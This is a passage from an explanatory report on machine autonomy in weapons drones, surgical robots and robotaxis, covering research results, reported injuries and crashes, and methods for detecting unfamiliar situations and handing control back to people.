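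Kramer reports that some experts also think weapons should eventually be required to have AI for humanitarian reasons. A weapon with a camera could check what it is about to hit, which a shell or an unguided bomb can't do. This argument is strongest where the alternative is heavy shelling and weaker where it is a careful pilot. It also works only if the software reliably recognizes civilians and doesn't attack them.

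Opponents of autonomous targeting doubt that AI can reliably choose and attack targets without supervision. A drone pilot known as Kasper told Kirichenko that AI should help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat. Another pilot, Whiskas, said that algorithms should not be trusted with human lives. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard known as Jack told Euromaidan Press that systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. All three have good reason to want better weapons, so their caution carries some weight.

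ARI points out that drones need autonomy most when communication fails, which is the main argument for it, but nobody can stop a mistaken attack at that point. A fault could also recur in every drone running the same software, much as several Waymo cars drove into the same closed lanes.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. If an autonomous drone kills civilians, the cause might be the training data, the software, the commander who chose the area, or a combination. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and doesn't properly cover such cases. He wanted governments to act at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In September, American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards from a draft UN text on AI weapons, according to a Washington Post report summarized in NV's *U.S. and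 Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Other governments argue that existing law is sufficient.

The two sides often talk about different kinds of autonomy. Terminal guidance already deals with much of the jamming problem, because a pilot can choose a target before the link breaks. It also has the best reported results. Letting drones choose their own targets helps mainly where no pilot can see the target first, or where there are too many targets for the available pilots. The 70–80% success rate can't justify letting drones do this, because a person had already chosen the target in those attacks.

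## What surgical robots can do without a surgeon's control

Some hospital robots already mill bone, irradiate tumours and reshape corneas without a surgeon operating the controls. They follow a plan a doctor has approved and work on parts of the body that keep their shape or move predictably. Operating on an organ such as the gallbladder is harder because the tissue shifts whenever an instrument touches it, and the robot must interpret what is in view as it operates.

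### Robots that follow a plan

Think Surgical's TSolution One prepares knee and hip bones for artificial joints. Software designs a plan for the individual patient, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. To carry out the plan, the robot has to know how the scan lines up with the patient on the table:

Position in the patient = R · (position in the scan) + t

Six numbers together describe the rotation R and the shift t. The surgical team can find them by locating a few points on the bone that also appear in the scan. Because bone keeps its shape, the robot can use the same six numbers to place every part of the plan, but an error in them moves the whole plan. If the rotation is off by one degree, a cut 100 millimetres from the centre of rotation is about 1.7 millimetres off. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* describes this alignment, along with tracking, as a persistent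 weakness of automation even on bone.

Three numbers for position and three for rotation cannot describe where every part of a gallbladder is, because it changes shape. When a gripper lifts it, one end may move several centimetres and the other hardly at all, while the ducts stretch and turn. A scan from the day before soon stops matching what the camera shows.

Other robots in clinical use also avoid this problem. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place before the laser starts, according to *Surgery 4.0*. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target such as a brain tumour. Some machines, including the CyberKnife, can follow a lung tumour by taking X-ray images at intervals and predicting the tumour's position from chest movement. The tumour's movement is predictable because breathing is regular and the beam doesn't push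 the tumour aside.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared, or cleared again with new features, between 2015 and 2023:

| Level | Robots | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: robot assistance | 42 | The da Vinci, which a surgeon controls continuously |
| 2: task autonomy | 4 | A water jet that removes prostate tissue along a treatment map |
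| 3: conditional autonomy | 3 | Robots that plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsies or the removal of hair follicles |
| 4 and 5: high and full autonomy | 0 | – |

"Surgery 4.0" puts laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4, but on a different scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* says the level 3 robots can suture, but none of the three robots on Lee's list does.

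These robots are good evidence that surgeons will hand over a well-defined task, but they provide little evidence about generalization. The FDA documents for only two of the 49 described machine learning features, which helped with jobs such as aligning scans and moving a camera. The hair robot's maker says the robot uses AI to track follicles and adjust when the patient moves. But follicles look much alike, and the patient loses only a hair if the robot makes a mistake.

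### How the gallbladder robot works

SRT-H, the system that Kim and colleagues tested on eight gallbladders, controls a da Vinci robot from camera images alone, without a scan or fixed plan to follow. It uses two neural networks: a high-level policy that plans in words and a low-level policy that moves the arms.

Every 3 seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the tissue. It outputs an instruction for the next step (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a possible correction (such as "move right arm to the right") and a flag for whether the correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag marks it as needed, and the next-step instruction otherwise. It combines what it receives with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and outputs about 2 seconds of movement.

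According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the robot's high-level policy correctly predicted the next step 97% of the time and whether the robot needed a correction 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 kinds 70% of the time.

The robot could complete every trial at these accuracies because not every error makes a trial fail. In five minutes, the high-level policy would make 100 decisions and name the wrong step in about 3 of them. Some of those errors are probably harmless, such as moving on to the next step a moment early, and the next decision can reverse many others. If each correction has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the last, the chance of three wrong ones in a row is under 3%. Repeated correction is good enough when a gripper has stopped in the wrong place, but not when the robot is cutting,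 because one wrong instruction can do permanent damage.

According to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded the training data by steering the robot through each task. They used clips that didn't lock and stopped short of closing the scissors, so they could repeat a task many times before doing it for real. They recorded about 530 demonstrations per organ, so the data vary a lot in how the instruments move but much less in anatomy.

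But imitation learning can't teach a robot skills that its demonstrators never showed. The assistants weren't surgeons, and even their demonstrations of recovering from slips don't include a torn artery or an inflamed duct.

### What the eight trials tested

Removing a gallbladder involves closing and cutting two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. SRT-H did only this part of the operation. Its 17 tasks were one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight moves that returned an instrument to its starting position, out of the way. A person loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would.

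The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs and corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one case, the clip applier was moving toward both tubes at once before a correction redirected it to one. The robot made about 48 corrections without a failed procedure, which is better evidence that it can recover from small errors than the eight successes alone. But by the rule of three, as many as 6% of such errors could lead to a failed procedure.

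In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. That seems a minor drawback, since if a surgeon needs 5 minutes for these steps, the robot would need only about 2 minutes more.

The team also changed the robot's starting position and imitated blood with red dye, which hadn't appeared in the training data. Kim and colleagues write that the robot still performed well, though their project page gives no success rate for the dye. The test shows that the robot has some tolerance for a change of colour, but real blood also keeps flowing, hides the tissue and may have to be stopped within seconds.

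Johns Hopkins announced that the robot had operated on a "lifelike patient", as The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) relates. In fact, it operated on an organ outside the body, and several difficulties of a real operation were missing:

- Besides not bleeding, ex vivo tissue doesn't move with the patient's breathing, and smoke or fluid is less likely to block the camera's view.
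- For the training recordings, people first cut away the surrounding tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. Since SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting, the test organs needed the same preparation.
- The team excluded about 10% of organs from the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If it chose the test organs in the same way, the robot never faced these cases.
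- The organs came from a commercial supplier of animal tissue. Patients usually have their gallbladder removed because it is diseased, and inflammation can make the tubes thick, stuck together and hard to tell apart.

The preparation before clipping and cutting matters most. *SurgStreamer* (2026) links bile duct injury, the most feared complication of this operation, to surgeons misidentifying structures at this stage. Guidelines therefore recommend clearly exposing the duct and artery that will be cut. In the trials, people had already done this, much as a drone pilot has already recognized the tank before terminal guidance takes over.

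SRT-H's instructions also identify the tubes as "left" and "right". This works on prepared organs, where there are only two tubes and the robot cuts both. In a patient, the robot would also have to recognize a third tube that it must not cut.

### When the tissue changes

A later study from the same Johns Hopkins laboratory tested more directly how learned skills carry over to unfamiliar tissue. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained robots on phantoms, which are artificial practice organs, and then tested them on pig tissue. One task was to cut a tube between clips that were already in place. The researchers used three types of AI model, with and without extra training on surgical videos, and ran 20 trials in each condition:

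| Model | Training | Phantom | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT | Phantom and videos | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0 | Phantom only | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0 | Phantom and videos | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom only | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom and videos | 70% | 55% | 50% |

ACT's success rate on the same task fell from 80% to 15% when the material changed. Chen and colleagues saw the phantom-trained robots misjudge depth or approach the wrong tube. In the abnormal organs, the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully exposed.

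Training on the videos helped a lot, but the videos for the cutting task came from the SRT-H training recordings, so the normal pig tissue was no longer unfamiliar to the models. The abnormal tissue is the better test of generalization, and the best models succeeded on it in 10 of 20 trials. The 95% interval for that result is about 27% to 73%, so even ACT's drop from 70% to 50% could be due to chance.

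In a second task, picking up a needle, training on more phantom demonstrations didn't improve performance on pig tissue. When the team doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000, average success rose from 80% to 83% on the phantom but fell from 18% to 8% on pig tissue. This fits what Xing's team found in other robots.

Broad earlier training helped in some cases. GR00T-H, which had already trained on a large collection of surgical robot data, picked up the needle on pig tissue in 40% of trials after further training only on phantoms, compared with 5% for ACT and 10% for π0. Its advantage in the cutting task was much smaller.

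SRT-H achieved its perfect record on the same kind of tissue it was trained on. The phantom results suggest that its performance could drop sharply in a living patient, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Operations on live animals

The first notable results in living animals came from an older robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). *From the operating room to the cloud* cites a 2016 report by Shademan and colleagues that STAR, under supervision, sewed together two ends of a pig's bowel with more consistent stitches than surgeons made by hand. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in 2022 STAR did this through small incisions in four live pigs, again with more evenly spaced stitches than experts made.

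STAR followed a fixed plan and relied on 3D imaging and fluorescent markers that people had placed on the tissue. Axel Krieger, who led the work on both STAR and SRT-H, compared STAR's approach to driving along a carefully mapped route. STAR therefore showed that a robot can sew live bowel very well once people have made the situation predictable.

Newer systems learn from examples or simulation and need fewer of these aids. In 2025, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its robot had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, using visual input alone (CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025)).

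Probably the most advanced experiment of 2026 took place in Seoul. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits and completed the procedure in three. It took 15 to 34 seconds to lift the appendix and cut it off with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one of the arms before the AI could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

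This robot worked on living tissue, but the surgeon still put the instruments in place, checked the starting position, and told the robot by keypress which phase of the operation it was in. SRT-H chose its own next step, but it worked on dead tissue. In none of these published experiments did a robot choose its own steps through a complete operation on living tissue.

Three successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The findings about training may be more useful. Yee and colleagues found that training their AI on dead rabbits first did not make it better at imitating the live recordings, as long as they used at least half of those recordings. They conclude that a robot for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. If this holds for gallbladders too, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations may help it less in a patient than one would expect from so many. But the rabbit robot needed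 only 135 minutes of live recordings, so it may not take much live data to make up the difference.

The team also found that a system can score better on recorded operations but behave worse. In a simulator, they compared versions in which they had let different amounts of a pretrained vision network change. As they let more of the network change, the error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which the robot pushed dangerously hard or drove an instrument into something rose from 6% to 69%. Open-loop tests of driving software can mislead engineers in the same way.

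In other live experiments in 2026, robots assisted surgeons. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a learned system grasped and stretched a pig's bowel while a surgeon worked with another instrument. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that kept the camera pointed at the surgeon's instruments in a live pig. The robot in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* controlled the view throughout operations on pigs, and surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Holding the camera is a promising first task for learned systems because it requires following the entire operation, but a mistake usually just gives the surgeon a bad view.

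The most widely reported robot surgery of 2026 took place in July, when a team at the University of California San Diego used Unitree G1 humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. Surgeons steered the robots remotely, as Shi (2026) explains in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, but some headlines gave the impression that the robots had operated by themselves, such as ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). The experiment shows that a fairly cheap general-purpose robot can handle standard surgical instruments well enough for a surgeon to work through it, but not whether the robot could decide what to do by itself.

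### New cameras and new hospitals

The surgeon in Seoul had to announce each phase because the software meant to recognize the phases had failed. Yee and colleagues had trained it on their own recordings, but the endoscope they used with the robot produced different images. On those images, the software agreed with the surgeon 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the four phases (25%).

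On dead rabbits, the same kind of software had typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. In the team's simulations, phase errors sharply reduced the robot's success. The robot reached the appendix and closed its jaws on it safely in 81% of attempts when it received the correct phase. This fell to 25% when it relied on software to identify the phase. That software had been trained on real video, which looked different from the simulation.

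Yee and colleagues compare the failure to a known problem with moving such software between hospitals, which differ in their cameras, lighting, instruments and habits. Surgeons may also do the steps in a different order. "SurgStreamer", which monitors surgical video for events a surgeon asks about, has a similar limitation. Its developers write that its perception must be trained for each procedure "and possibly for each centre".

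Results from one endoscope on one day can't show how large the drop usually is. To measure it, researchers would need to train a system at several hospitals and test it at others that contributed no data. Such tests are much easier to run than robot trials because they need only recorded video and put no patient at risk. Researchers would also need to run them before claiming that a robot can work in hospitals generally. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran all their trials on one robot in one laboratory.

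### Developers' claims and surgeons' doubts

Krieger said SRT-H "is like teaching a robot to navigate any road, in any condition", and that such robots "truly understand surgical procedures". Kim said the work showed that AI can be "reliable enough for surgical autonomy".

The evidence doesn't support comparing SRT-H to a vehicle that can drive on any road. SRT-H worked without the markers and fixed plan that STAR needed, which is a big advance, but the organs were prepared and much like those in its training data. When the same laboratory later tried abnormal organs, the best of its new systems failed in half its attempts at a single cut. The claims in the SRT-H paper are also more modest than those in the announcement. Kim and colleagues call the result "step-level autonomy" and a milestone toward clinical use.

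Reviews of the field are more cautious. "The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery" predicts that breathing, organ movement and the closeness of the great vessels will delay autonomy in chest surgery. "From the operating room to the cloud" predicts that robots will take over well-defined subtasks one at a time, under a surgeon's supervision, as evidence accumulates. "Robot-assisted spinal surgery" describes robots' autonomous tasks in spinal surgery as "narrow, structured, and supervised".

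The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and take over. Jeff Jopling, a surgeon who worked on SRT-H, compares its development to the training of residents, who master different parts of an operation at different rates. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon robots will be able to do the difficult parts, such as exposing the duct or controlling a bleed, and success at clipping is weak evidence about when that will happen.

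### Reported injuries from AI-assisted navigation

AI can also contribute to injuries when a surgeon holds the instruments, by giving the surgeon wrong information. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News republished it as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

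Acclarent added machine learning to its TruDi surgical navigation system in 2021, about three years after the system went on sale. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, roughly nine times as many per year. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

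Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to any injury.

The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made the device more dangerous. Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so it is impossible to calculate an injury rate. The FDA may also receive several reports about one incident, and it warns that reports alone can't establish a cause.

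It isn't clear that the AI contributed to the reported errors either. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Showing where an instrument is seems to be a separate function, which can go wrong without any AI if the scan is badly aligned with the patient's head. Investigators would need the device's logs to see which part failed, and whether it failed on unusual or ordinary anatomy.

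Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Even reports of an algorithm's error may be wrong. In at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but the company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, and it declined to explain every case in full.

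Recalls are firmer evidence because they involve a confirmed problem with a product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. This suggests that companies are finding many problems only after doctors have started using the devices, though it doesn't show that AI caused the faults. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market without tests on patients because their makers can point to an earlier device, sometimes one without AI.

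## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and returning control to a person

Unfamiliar situations, such as a closed lane or unusual anatomy, would be less dangerous if a system could detect them and then stop or hand the decision to a person. Stopping helps only if it is safer than carrying on, and a person who takes over needs enough time to understand what is going on.

### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

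The simplest sign is low confidence. A classifier typically turns its raw scores z into percentages like this:

Confidence in category i = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

The sum covers every category the system was trained to recognise. Suppose those are only cars, trucks and pedestrians, and the system gives a sofa on the road raw scores of 5 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian. The formula yields 98% confidence in "car" because it compares these categories only with one another. This helps explain why the Air Force's missile finder reported such high confidence when it was usually wrong.

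Engineers can also train several models that differ only in their random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a warning. There is some evidence for this approach, since D'Amour's classifiers performed alike on ordinary images but differently on pixelated ones. But models trained on the same data can share a shortcut. If they had all learned to tell stars from moons by position, they would all mistake a star for a moon when it appeared where moons usually do, and there would be no disagreement to warn of the error. Running five models also takes about five times the computing power, which a small drone may not have.

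Another option is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. A neural network describes each image by a list of numbers, called features. If feature i has mean μ(i) and standard deviation σ(i) in the training data, one simple measure is:

Distance = √( Σ [(x(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i)]² )

An image that is 3 standard deviations off on one feature, 4 on another and average on the rest has a distance of 5. This distance depends on what the features record, so it won't reflect how unusual ice looks if the network's features leave out road texture. An image may also be far from the training data for a harmless reason, such as a strange advertisement on a passing bus.

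Detectors tend to do much better on inputs that are very different from the training data than on those only slightly different. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested a detector on a standard image benchmark. With the threshold set so that 5% of familiar images caused false alarms, it missed about 17% of clearly different images and about 60% of images that resembled the familiar categories. Newer detectors may do better, but ordinary cones in a new arrangement are closer to the second group, which is harder to detect.

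### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score like these into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the system hasn't trained on. For each one they calculate a score that is high when the correct answer fits badly, such as 1 minus the system's confidence in that answer. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the system lists every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. Then:

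P(correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and an α of 5%, k is 950. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950. This probability holds even for a bad system, which produces longer lists. A drone could act when the list contains only "tank" and hand the decision to its operator when the list contains "tank" and "tractor".

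The same method can set an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. If the score is the distance from the training data, at most 5% of familiar inputs will set off the alarm. But this limits only false alarms, and doesn't guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs.

The proof assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. In snow, for instance, scores may run higher than in the calibration examples, so a new score no longer has an equal chance of taking each place. What remains is a weaker guarantee:

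P(correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α − V

V, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of cases. In the earlier example, roadworks went from 1 scene in 1,000 to 1 in 50. If nothing else changed, V is 0.019 and the guarantee drops from 95% to 93.1%. If every new scene has snow and none of the old ones did, V is 1 and the guarantee disappears. Engineers can restore the guarantee by weighting the old examples by q(x)/p(x), but they usually don't know this ratio.

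The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 1% of scenes contain roadworks, the system could leave the correct answer off its list in every one of them and still meet its 95% target overall.

### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar situations are rare, so most alarms from even a good detector are false. In a large fleet, a small number of people could have to handle them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company's 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles a week, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time.

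Suppose a detector makes one judgement per mile, and a car meets an unfamiliar situation once in 10,000 miles. The detector catches 95% of these situations and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary miles. Over 4 million miles in a week, it would raise 380 genuine alarms and about 200,000 false ones, so about 1 in 527 would be genuine. Each agent would answer about 17 alarms an hour and see a genuine one roughly every 31 hours. The agents would probably come to expect the next alarm to be harmless.

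The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Engineers could get closer to this by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar situations.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote workers help their cars. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often the cars need help, or how often they request it unnecessarily.

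### Stopping and waiting for an answer

A car has the easiest fallback of the three kinds of machine because it can usually stop. Stopping normally causes a delay and some risk that another vehicle will hit the car from behind. These problems get worse when many cars stop at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (2026), the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 PM requests began to arrive much faster than usual and answers took longer.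 Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

A simple queue shows why the trouble could start so suddenly. Suppose 20 agents each answer one request a minute. If 19 requests arrive every minute, the agents keep up. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes, even though the cars drive as well as they did an hour earlier.

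Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number stuck at dark signals. But according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

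*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists some of the consequences. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another Waymo car at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but thinks its staff were too busy to record many incidents. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service, so suspending service doesn't immediately clear the streets.

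A single car can reasonably wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out until a person answers its request for help. This fallback failed because hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of people at once. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

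Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so they request help less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. At the city's hearing, a Waymo manager blamed the delays partly on the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The changes therefore leave more decisions to the cars. That seems sensible for dark signals, since the cars had crossed thousands of them, but it helps less in other emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused its service.

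### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, about a month after the school bus recall, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the NTSB. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car passed the bus.

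The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent got the answer wrong, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Markey's office asks about two explanations, both of which look unlikely. The agent probably had an American driving licence, because Waymo exempts only its overseas agents from needing one and this agent was in Michigan. Outdated video is also an unlikely cause. The median delay between a car and Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, too short to hide a stop arm that was out the whole time, though a bad connection that morning could have made the delay longer.

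The Austin car followed dangerous advice from an agent, although Waymo describes agents' answers as advice that its system can reject, and all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

A system can weigh an answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and that agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

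0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high to drive past children. A "No" from a second agent who judged the scene independently would lower it to about 0.4% and add a short wait. But a rule that sends every doubtful case to two agents would double the number of requests, which would have made the problems during the power cut worse.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

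Stopping in the lane and pulling over to the side are different fallbacks, and choosing between them requires some understanding of the scene. The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, shows what can happen when a car gets this wrong. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
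|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits a pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
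| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Clearing the lane after a side impact is usually sensible, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA describes this mistake. The software classified the crash as a lateral collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Engineers call the end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't minimal.

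The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, so nobody could intervene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also by Koopman, argues that the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by waiting for remote confirmation after the collision. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

The car eventually stopped because the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip, and the software reacted to the slipping without recognizing that anyone was there. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A system can therefore detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. But the software didn't react until four seconds after the car had begun to move, and it never identified the woman's feet and lower legs, which were in a side camera's view throughout.

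In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, then stopped in its lane and stayed there. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to the kerb. Koopman recommends this order of events, although this was an easier case because the child had got up and walked away.

### How quickly people can take over

A remote agent assisting a stationary car can usually take a few seconds to assess the situation, but a Level 3 driver or a weapon's operator may have to understand a scene that is still moving.

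ARI cites a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter that measured how long this takes. The researchers showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 200 metres in 7 seconds and 580 metres in 20.

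The participants were watching a screen and waiting for the test. A driver who has been reading may need longer, and also has to steer. But drivers don't always need to understand everything around them, since they need to know less to brake for a stopped truck than to change lanes.

ARI concludes that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about 7. It wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. The 5-second figure is partly a guess, because it applies findings about judging where cars are on a road to the different task of judging whether a vehicle on a screen is hostile.

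More time won't help if people simply accept what the machine recommends. In a 2012 review of experiments on this tendency, called automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled several studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely than no advice. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, bad advice would raise that to about 25, which is a real harm but far fewer errors than if they always followed the advice. ARI cites research by Mary Cummings that found people more likely to accept a machine's recommendation under time pressure, so the effect in combat could be larger.

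The best-known military cases involve the American Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. First, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, which automatically started an attack on another friendly aircraft. According to a study that ARI quotes, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

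ARI treats the second case as an example of people approving a machine's decisions. But the case looks at least as much like an example of a badly designed control, because the director didn't mean to approve an attack. The Patriot followed rules written by engineers, so the case is weak evidence about machine learning. It does show that adding a human step gives people control only if they know what the step does.

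### When nobody can answer in time

Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, which is the main military argument for autonomy. The drone can then continue toward a target that a person has already chosen, break off, or choose a target itself.

A drone that continues its attack relies on an earlier decision, and the longer it flies, the more the scene may have changed. At 100 kilometres per hour, it needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 250 metres, and a pedestrian can walk into the blast area. Terminal guidance can follow the car, but the drone would need a separate ability to notice the pedestrian.

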